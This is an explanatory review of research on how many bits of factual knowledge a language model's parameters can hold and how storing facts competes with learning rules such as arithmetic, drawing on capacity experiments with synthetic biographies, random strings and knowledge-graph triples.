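# Do pretrained language models store facts or learn to reason? What fits in a fixed number of parameters

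## What it means for a model to store a fact or learn to reason

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network that has learned to predict text well can also name the author of a novel, put a verb in the right form and add two numbers. It has to do all of this with the same fixed set of parameters. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find out how much of that set is used for storing particular things and how much for methods of working things out.

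### Tokens, parameters and prediction

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. English words are mostly one token each, but a German title used as an example in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) has 12 words and 27 tokens. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and their count is the model's size. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. A single parameter cannot hold 37 tokens, so the model cannot keep a copy of its whole training text and must compress or discard most of it.

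During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm feeds the network passages from this text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. These shifts are meant to reduce a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 3 when p is 1/8, and very large when p is near zero. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A prompt, by contrast, changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes from that context, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A fact that a user pastes into a prompt therefore takes up no room in the parameters.

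Any kind of knowledge that helps the model predict the next token lowers the penalty. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of sentences with a missing last word include one that requires a sense of word meaning (the room wasn't just big, it was *enormous*), one that requires mathematics (the square root of 4 is *2*) and one that requires literary history (the author of *A Room of One's Own* is *Virginia Woolf*). Grammar helps too, since a network that has picked up subject-verb agreement will assign less probability to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Nothing in the procedure distinguishes blanks that test memory from those that test reasoning.

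### Two tables

Memory and reasoning need different amounts of room, which is measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If the year is between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 candidates, so it carries about 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512.

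Suppose a table lists 1,000 people and their birthdays, with the birthdays drawn at random. Each birthday carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information, and no encoding scheme can reduce the memory needed to store any such table below that average. There are 365¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, and a memory of k bits, which has only 2ᵏ states, needs a different state for each one. So 2ᵏ must be at least 365¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes k at least 8,512. Knowing 999 of the birthdays doesn't help predict the last one, and a table of 2,000 people needs twice the space.

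The second table lists the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers. It has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. The sums run from 200 to 1,998, so each takes 11 bits, and the full list would take about 8.9 million bits, roughly a thousand times as many as the birthdays. But column addition with carrying generates every entry, and it requires only the 100 sums of two single digits, at 5 bits each, and a few instructions for using them. The same rule covers the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers with almost no extra bits. Unlike the table of birthdays, the table of sums is compressible, meaning that it fits into far fewer bits than a list of its entries, because a rule generates them.

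If a parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, the parameters needed to store facts should grow in proportion to the number of facts, while a rule should need a roughly fixed number however many cases it covers. At 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the estimates that Li cites, the 1,000 birthdays would take up at least 4,256 parameters. Facts and rules also differ in how often they improve predictions. Knowing a birthday lowers the prediction penalty by about 8.5 bits each time that birthday appears in the text, which is seldom for most people, while the addition rule lowers the penalty for every sum, including sums that appear only once. A network short of capacity should therefore drop rare facts before common rules, though experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do this.

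Real facts are rarely as patternless as random birthdays. Li grants that European capitals tend to be large cities, so a model that hasn't stored a particular capital can still make a good guess. The model has to store only what such guesses leave open. Li therefore counts an association of an entity, an attribute and a value as incompressible only if the value does not follow from other known facts or from regularities of the language. This is a reasonable definition of a fact for measuring capacity.

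A more serious gap in the argument is that it shows how small a description of the sums could be, but not whether training ever finds that description. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by comparing spelling, birthdays and counting. Spelling has a pattern, and models have learned it. Birthdays have none, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, gave three different wrong dates for the first author's birthday, despite instructions to answer only if it knew. Counting letters follows a rule, but the same model failed to capture it: in ten trials, it counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier distinguished "arbitrary" facts from "systematic" ones such as arithmetic, and found no statistical reason why pretraining should produce errors about systematic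 facts. Since such errors do occur, they must come from the network or its training.

### Four things under one word

People say that a model "knows" something in at least four senses. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867." A model might reproduce the sentence exactly when given its first few words. This is verbatim memorization, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines as near token-exact retrieval that survives only small changes to the wording. A model might instead answer "Warsaw" however the question about Curie's birthplace is worded. It then "knows" the fact in the sense that the association doesn't depend on one string of words. This independence from wording is a matter of degree. Nwadike and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that answers a question in one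 direction fails when asked for the same association in reverse.

Working out that Curie was 36 when she received her first Nobel Prize, in December 1903, also requires a procedure for finding the interval between two dates, which works equally well for people who don't appear in the training text. To understand the sentence at all, a model needs linguistic structure, meaning the syntax, word forms and basic word meanings that let "was born in" introduce a place or a year.

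Researchers disagree about how much of the procedural part counts as reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word for search, in which each intermediate result determines both the next step and when to stop. They look for reasoning in the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, because a single pass through a network of fixed depth performs a fixed number of operations. By their definition, adding two three-digit numbers would hardly qualify, since it always takes three columns. That restriction is sensible for designing a test of reasoning, but a broader definition is more useful for the question of capacity. It includes any procedure that also works on cases absent from the training text, because such a procedure lets a few parameters replace a long list.

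The borders between the four are not sharp. The products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 follow from a rule, but there are only 81 of them and they come up constantly, so a model may do better to store them. The column-addition rule itself relies on a small stored table of single-digit sums. Law also mixes storage and calculation. A model can know that a limitation period is six years only by storing it, because a legislature chose that number arbitrarily, but deciding whether a particular claim came too late takes a calculation. Language has arbitrary entries too, such as "went", which doesn't follow the rule that produces "walked".

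Common inferences are even harder to classify as recall or reasoning. A model that continues "it rained all night" with wet streets may have inferred that the rain wet them, or it may be repeating a pairing that was common in its training data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, observe that a model may also have memorized rules of inference from its training data, and they treat memorization and reasoning as the ends of a continuum. Most people would put arithmetic at the reasoning end, but it behaved more like recall when the researchers removed weights from a model. They caution that this may simply be because arithmetic depends on mechanisms that are easily disrupted.

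Whether a question requires reasoning also depends on what was in the model's training text. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second can complete the 10,001st as a familiar pattern.

### How the question arose

The question in its modern form goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). A knowledge base is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Engineers have traditionally filled these databases using complex software that extracts facts from text. Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model trained only to predict words could serve instead. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence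 such as "Dante was born in ___", and they scored it by how often it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

The best model that Petroni and colleagues tested, Google's BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, was right 74.5% of the time on one-to-one relations such as *capital of*. On dates of birth it was right 1.4% of the time, slightly below the 1.9% that a program could reach by always giving the same answers. This contrast fits the argument from compressibility but does not prove it, since the training text also mentions capitals far more often than most people's birthdays. Part of the model's success seems to have been educated guessing. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type (Rome, for a composer from Florence), and its accuracy rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did. However,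 Petroni and colleagues used only one hand-written sentence for each relation and found that other wordings sometimes did better, so they regarded their scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge the models contained.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how a model's size affects its recall of facts. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer quiz questions with no text to consult, which they compared to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz websites, the model with 220 million parameters scored 29.1 and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1, a gain of 21 points for a fiftyfold increase in parameters.

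Those scores do not measure capacity. When Roberts and colleagues gave the largest model additional pretraining on restoring names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences, its score rose to 60.5 with no change in its size. Evidently the parameters had still had room, or had been filled with other things. The method also doesn't show where the knowledge is stored. Roberts and colleagues wrote that the model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way", and the training does not guarantee that it will learn any particular fact. They also noted that their questions tested trivia, and hoped to try questions that require reasoning next.

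### A budget for parameters

If facts, procedures and language all draw on the same parameters, it is natural to write the total as a sum. Li does so:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

Here N is the number of parameters, and the three terms are the shares that go to specific facts, to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and to linguistic competence. Li applies the formula in a survey of released models. Better training methods may encode procedures and grammar more compactly, which would shrink the second and third terms, but they cannot shrink the first below the information content of the facts. The formula therefore predicts that a small new model could match a large old one at reasoning and still store far fewer facts.

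Li posits this division but does not measure it. Nobody has shown that the three shares are separate sets of weights, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. A network needs linguistic structure to recognize a question about Marie Curie before it can retrieve anything about her, and Li concedes that even the purest factual question requires some parsing. If one parameter helps to store a fact and also helps to apply a rule, it does not belong to either share alone, and overlapping shares do not add up to the total. The categories are also defined by different criteria. Facts and procedures differ in whether a rule can compress them, whereas language is a subject matter that contains both rules and exceptions. The formula is therefore best read as a way to account for a limited amount of information, and the network itself should not be assumed to be divided in the same way.

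Even so, the fixed number of parameters lets us ask specific questions. How is a model's capacity divided, and does storing more facts leave less room for procedures? How do new facts get into the parameters during and after pretraining, and what do they disturb? Can a model judge whether what it has learned is true? OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes the reason for this last question, which is that statements in pretraining text aren't labeled true or false. Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong claims about a person's birthday for every right one, and learning a wrong date that the training text repeats lowers the prediction penalty just as well as learning the right date would.

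## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) is the source of the figure of 2 bits per parameter used to calculate that the table of 1,000 birthdays needs about 4,256 parameters. Nobody knows how many bits of fact a web crawl contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models on invented people. A program drew these people's details at random, so the number of bits could be calculated exactly.

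### Invented biographies

Each person has a name, a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program turns these into a short paragraph by picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. This allows more than 11 trillion different paragraphs per person, so the same paragraph rarely appears twice in training and memorizing exact wording helps the model little. Each occurrence of a fact counts as one exposure, regardless of wording.

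The number of equally likely values for each attribute determines how many bits are needed to store one person's attributes. The city of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
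| Total | | 47.59 |

The name costs less than one might expect. There are 160 million possible names, and picking out one of them takes about 27 bits. But a set of a million names is the same set in any order, and not having to record the order saves about 20 bits per name. By the paper's formula, each name costs log₂(160,000,000 / 1,000,000), or about 7.3 bits. One person therefore comes to about 55 bits and a million people to about 55 million bits, which would fill some 27 million parameters at 2 bits each. (This total is arithmetic from the paper's counts and not a result that Allen-Zhu and Li report.)

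A trained model seldom knows everything with certainty, so the researchers needed a way to credit partial knowledge. They add up the prediction penalty over the tokens that carry the name and the attributes, and ignore filler such as "was born on". A model that knows nothing about a person's birth city gives each of the 200 cities a probability of 1/200. It pays a penalty of 7.64 bits and earns no credit. If it gives the right city a probability of 1/4, it pays 2 bits and earns the other 5.64. For N people the total is

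stored bits ≥ N × (log₂ 160,000,000 − name penalty) + N × (47.59 − attribute penalty)

where the penalties are averages per person, in bits. Even a perfect model pays log₂ N for the name, because at the start of a new biography it can do no better than to give all N names the same chance.

The proof of this formula extends the counting argument for the birthdays to models that are partly right. The proof covers only the average over many random datasets, because a programmer could write the answers for any single dataset into the network's design, and the model would then need no parameters to store them.

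Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models at every size held at least 2 bits per parameter, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, and none held more than 2.3. Models whose dataset required at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost all of it. After 100 exposures, the most any model held was a little above 1 bit per parameter, about half as much.

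The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions. The researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?") and then asked about the other half. The models answered nearly as well as they completed the original sentences, except at the limit of capacity, where accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2. Varied wording in the training text matters for this. When each person had a single fixed paragraph, the models stored only slightly fewer bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about what they had stored. A count of stored bits can therefore overstate how much a model can recall when asked.

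### Precision, experts and junk

Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer binary digits after training to save memory, which they call quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their 16-bit models to 8 bits per parameter (int8) and found no loss of capacity, even in models that already held as many facts as they could. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits of information, so these models, at 2 bits per parameter, used a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

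The total number of parameters seems to matter more than the number in use at any moment. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The test model had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. Otherwise, architecture made little difference when training was long. Even models without the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, they stored less than other models by a factor of more than 1.5, which suggests that they learn more slowly, not that they can hold less. Later papers have also used the biographies as a test. *Physics of Language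 Models* (2025), a later part of the same series, uses them at 100 exposures to compare architectures, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies them to models that run the same layers repeatedly.

All of these models were trained only on useful facts. To imitate the web, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people. Junk people appeared so rarely (most never appeared) that learning about them had no benefit. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored 20 times fewer bits of them than without the junk. More repetition recovered most of this loss. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, the model stored 3 times fewer bits after 300 exposures with junk and 1.3 times fewer after 1,000.

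Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the harm comes from a constant supply of new, unlearnable detail more than from the volume of other text. Starting every useful biography with a special marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nothing in training identified the marker as a sign of quality.

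*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a sharper effect in models that learned synthetic biographies alongside other text. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until model size passed a threshold, then climbed quickly above 60%. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold, below which longer training barely helped. Allen-Zhu and Li did see a recovery, possibly because their useful text made up an eighth of the total, a share above the threshold.

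These results should temper the best-known claim in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would hold 14 billion bits. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that textbooks have at most 16 billion, based on publishers' catalogues and an assumed 160,000 words per book. They "believe" these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word, but they did not measure this. The estimate also assumes that the model is exposed to every fact about 1,000 times and can use its whole capacity to store facts.

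### Random strings

A biography model has to learn some English as well as the facts, and the English doesn't count toward its score. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set out to measure everything a model can hold. They had to distinguish memory from skill, which is difficult because a model that prints the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen the answer in training or may have multiplied, and the output is the same either way.

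They therefore define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular training text, beyond its information about the process that produces such text. They measure it by compression. A coding method can use any model's predictions to compress a passage to about as many bits as its prediction penalty. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits using a reference model that captures the general patterns of the text, and 30 bits using both the reference model and the trained model. The trained model has then memorized 70 bits of the passage. If the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference model does, it has memorized none of it.

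Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random text, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. As the dataset grew, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for instance, levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

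Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, from which they had removed duplicates. The models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they were full. Just before that point, their predictions on unseen text had been getting worse. Once the dataset, measured in bits, exceeded the model's capacity, unintended memorization fell and predictions on unseen text began to improve. As "one theory", the researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store its examples separately has to share information between them, and that this shared information carries over to new text.

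If that is right, a shortage of room helps push a network from storing data toward learning rules. The experiment shows that the two happen together in small models trained on 64-token passages, which suggests a causal link but doesn't prove it. Large models are far beyond the turning point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Morris and colleagues say one recent model did, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token.

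### Why 2 and 3.6 are different quantities

Li combines the two results into a single range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That is convenient for rough sizing, but the experiments counted different things. The 3.6 bits include every bit by which a model can shorten its training strings. The 2 bits include only names and attribute values, and exclude the capacity that the biography models used for sentence templates, for spelling names across several tokens, and for the list of 300 universities. The biography models also had to connect a value to a name through changing wording, while a model trained on random strings needs only to continue a sequence it has seen in exactly that form.

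Training also differed. Morris and colleagues ran a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so every string in a set of 16,000 appeared about 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Their models stored less when there were so many strings that each appeared only a few hundred times. They describe their figure as slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which they say came from quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li had measured 2 bits per parameter before quantizing.

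No experiment has separated these causes by training the same model on both kinds of data for the same time. Random strings also don't guarantee a higher figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) used them to test adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays fixed. After a short training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it measured a lower bound of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. To estimate how many facts a model can store and recall, 2 bits per parameter is the better figure, while 3.6 is closer to a ceiling for the whole network.

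### Facts from real tables

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, replaced invented people with real companies. Their source was a commercial table of 10 million firms with 22 fields, such as legal representative, founding date and longitude. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could reproduce 95% exactly. For a fixed amount of training, this number rose in a straight line with the size of the model, and a line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted a model with 308 million. (These counts leave out the embedding table, which holds the model's entry for each token.)

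Capacity also rose with the number of epochs, or passes through the data, along the curve

C = C* − α × exp(−β × epochs)

where C* is the limit and α and β are constants. It approached the limit at about 1,000 epochs. When Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than C*, it still failed to learn them all after 3,000 epochs. At the other end of the curve, with fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could hold almost nothing to the required standard. Saturation near 1,000 repetitions agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, given that the two groups worked with different data and a different test of success.

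Lu and colleagues also trained models on facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion of them. Extending their line, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata in 100 epochs, or about 67 parameters per fact. This is far more than the 7 billion parameters Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Part of the gap comes from training time and from the 95% standard, which gives no credit for near misses, but most of it probably comes from what each group set out to store. If a Wikidata fact carried only 9 bits, as much as a founding year, 15 billion of them would amount to 135 billion bits, nearly ten times what Allen-Zhu and Li allowed for all of Wikipedia and the textbooks.

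The models made poor use of the redundancy in real tables. A model that learned each company's legal representative and also the reverse, from representative to company, did no better than one that learned the reverse facts of unrelated companies. The same was true of differences in longitude between two companies, even though the model was also learning the longitudes, from which the differences follow by subtraction. Only closely matched attributes of the same company, such as its type and its type code, took up less space together than separately.

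### The smallest network that holds N facts

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that could learn a given set of facts perfectly. Each fact was a random triple of a subject, a relation and an object, with one token for each entity and each relation. The networks had one layer, and the researchers varied their width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

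The required width grew very slowly, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

so that, once N is large, each doubling of the number of facts adds only about 2 to the width. Basareh and colleagues contrast this with the linear growth in earlier work and conclude that language models may have "substantially greater knowledge capacity" than previous estimates indicate.

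Whether the two findings conflict depends on which parameters one counts. The logarithm describes the network's width, and the parameters that do the processing grow roughly as the square of the width, so they too remain few, with 4,617 for 49,920 facts. But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 parameters could hold no more than 148,000 even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for every token. With three facts per entity, the table needs a new row for every three facts, and at this size it makes up 99% of the network. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

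Another of their experiments shows where the information goes when the table shrinks. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, which cut the vocabulary by a factor of 48. The smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to about 45. The parameter counts and the last column below are calculated from their widths and their formula for network size.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Parameters in the table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter |
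|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 55,302 | 522 | 2.2 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 22,496 | 17,898 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 1.8 |

As the table got smaller, the rest of the network had to grow to compensate, and the bits per parameter stayed near 2. Adding layers also left the figure near 2. At a width of 8, a model with one layer could learn 730 facts and a model with sixteen layers could learn 4,850, which by the same calculation is 2.0 and 1.9 bits per parameter.

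The logarithmic law is therefore a finding about width and gives no reason to expect large models to hold more than the earlier estimates allow. A chatbot has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for each new person in its training data. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the law holds with a table of fixed size. They also cite a proof that a network can memorize N facts with a number of parameters proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. For random facts with many possible values, each parameter must then carry more bits as N grows, because the counting argument shows that at a fixed precision the number of parameters must grow at least linearly with N.

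Their result on redundancy may be more valuable. When facts were symmetric (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A) or followed from two others, a smaller network was enough for any dataset of 360 facts or more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done. So the waste that Lu and colleagues observed may be partly due to ordinary training settings. It doesn't follow that large models exploit such redundancy in practice, since nobody tunes a large training run with more than a hundred trials.

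### How far the numbers carry

The agreement on roughly 2 bits is impressive because it holds for both biographies and bare triples, and across networks that differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. However, all of these networks are small. The largest in the capacity measurements had about half a billion parameters, and Basareh and colleagues' largest had about 320,000. It is reasonable to guess that the figure also holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but nobody has checked this by the same method, partly because it takes so much computing time. One run with data on 10 million people took Allen-Zhu and Li 8.5 days on 64 processors.

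Uniformly random facts are also a special case, since real facts are partly predictable. In Lu and colleagues' table, a company's name often contains the name of a region, so a model could sometimes guess the longitude of a company it had never seen. A model could hold more of these partly predictable facts than the 2-bit rule implies.

Repetition is the most serious limit. A birthplace that appears on three web pages gets far fewer than 35 exposures, let alone 1,000. Basareh and colleagues tested facts of very unequal frequency and found similar growth in width, but even the rarest facts appeared in every pass, up to 40,000 times. Timing matters too. Lu and colleagues trained a model on longitudes, and it could learn 20.9% of them. After they trained it on book authors, it reproduced none of the longitudes. A rare fact that appears only early in pretraining could be lost in the same way.

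The number of exposures needed to learn a fact may not be constant, though. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models memorize faster as training goes on. In 12-layer models trained on sequences of differing frequency, the number of presentations needed to memorize a sequence fell roughly as k^−0.7, where k is the sequence's frequency rank (1 for the most frequent). The sequence of rank 100 would therefore need about 1/25 as many presentations as the most frequent one. Rarer sequences tend to appear later in training, which suggests that the models had become more efficient by then. In a test that supports this, one-layer models were switched to new data partway through training and then needed fewer presentations than before to memorize sequences of equal rank. The decline with rank eventually stops, but at higher ranks in larger models.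 A large model late in its training may therefore learn a fact from far fewer exposures than the small models in these experiments, all of which started from random parameters.

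## What happens when facts and rules compete for the same parameters

The capacity experiments trained networks on facts alone, or on facts mixed with junk, so they cannot show whether storing facts reduces a network's ability to apply rules. To test that, researchers have to vary a model's size, training text or design and measure both abilities. Facts and rules could compete for space, with each new fact displacing something else once the parameters are full. In that case, a larger model should lose less. They could also compete for training signal. Every passage about a birthday takes the place of one that might have taught arithmetic, and every adjustment that makes the birthday more probable may disturb parameters used for arithmetic. This competition for training signal could occur even in a model with spare capacity.

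### Small models and spare room

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained very small models, which read and write one character at a time, on two tasks. The first was single-digit addition and subtraction. Of the 200 possible problems, they held back the four that combine 5 and 7 and trained the models on the other 196. Each model had ten attempts at each of the four, and a model that solves them has done more than memorize its examples. The second task was a list of 50 statements of the form "Capital of X is Y", which a model can only memorize.

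| Parameters | Held-back problems (trained on arithmetic only) | Capitals (trained on capitals only) | Held-back problems (trained on both) | Capitals (trained on both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

(The parameter counts are for the arithmetic models. The others are slightly larger because they have more characters to represent and a longer context.)

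The smallest model extrapolated but could not learn the capitals, while the larger ones learned the capitals but did not extrapolate. After training on both tasks, no model extrapolated, and the smallest got only 31% of additions and 39% of subtractions right. Barron and White conclude that a small model has no room to memorize and so must find the underlying structure, while a larger model memorizes instead. Training the largest model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 made no difference.

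There is some reason to doubt this explanation. Each answer is one of 19 values (0 to 18 for sums, −9 to 9 for differences), so all 196 answers contain at most about 830 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold about 2,900 bits, more than enough to memorize them. It may have stored information much less efficiently than the larger networks behind the 2-bit figure, but nobody measured this. The model also didn't learn much of a rule, since on problems with numbers up to 19 it got none of the new additions right and 4.75% of the new subtractions. Besides adding a new subject, the joint training lengthened the context from 9 characters to 24 and gave part of every batch to capitals.

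These results may not apply to large language models. The largest model here had about 6,000 parameters per character of its arithmetic text, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 37 tokens per parameter, far too many to memorize. Barron and White also cite work by Maltoni and Ferrara in which a model built from the same code did generalize on binary addition and multiplication. This small workshop study does show that a model with many parameters and few examples can fit its training data without finding the rule.

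Larger experiments raised the same worry. *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* (2025) warned that "overparameterization might hurt reasoning", but its revised version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), makes a weaker claim. The researchers trained models from scratch on triples from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labeled relations. They tested the models on missing triples that follow from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models chose each answer from ten options, without a chain of thought.

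On a graph of 310,116 real facts, the error on inferred triples first fell as models got larger and then rose again, even though the error on the training triples kept falling. But the rise appeared only after prolonged training. When Wang and colleagues judged each model by its best point during training, the larger models could match the smallest model that reached the lowest error, so the extra parameters were unnecessary for this task.

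Wang and colleagues also generated artificial graphs to see what raises the smallest sufficient size. Adding triples, entities or types of relation raised it, but adding rules hardly did. This suggests that reasoning about a large body of facts takes many parameters mainly because of the facts, which fits the compressibility argument well.

Their headline figure needs more care. They found that the smallest sufficient model needs about 124 more parameters for each additional bit of "graph search entropy", which they turn into a limit of 0.008 bits per parameter. This looks 250 times worse than the 2 bits for storage, but the two figures measure different quantities. Graph search entropy is

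H = number of entities × (log λ + H_r)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of connections, and so reflects how many routes a random walk could take, and H_r measures how unpredictable the relation labels are along the way. It describes how complicated the graph is to explore, and the number of bits needed to store the graph can be quite different. Wang and colleagues make the same point, so nobody should read the ratio as the price of reasoning relative to memory.

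### Dividing a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. The number of arithmetic operations that training requires is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, but one with 400 million parameters can train on only 2.5 billion. Predictions get worse if the model is too small to fit the text well or so large that it trains on too little text. The compute-optimal parameter count is the size in between that gives the lowest prediction penalty.

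Developers usually find this size by measuring the penalty on a general sample of text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether different skills have different optimal sizes. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they plotted the penalty on correct answers to a set of test questions against model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the optimal size. They did this for knowledge questions, such as those in TriviaQA, and for programming tasks, which stood in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. They formed their hypotheses on one group of test sets and checked them on another.

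For the same computing power, the optimal model size was larger for knowledge questions than for general text and smaller for code, so knowledge benefited more from additional parameters and code from additional training text.

The training text could have caused this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80% at the smallest budget. Raising either share increased the optimal model size for that skill, presumably because there was more to learn. But at equal shares (for example, 40% factual text in one mixture and 40% code in another), the optimal size was still larger for knowledge, and it grew faster as the share increased.

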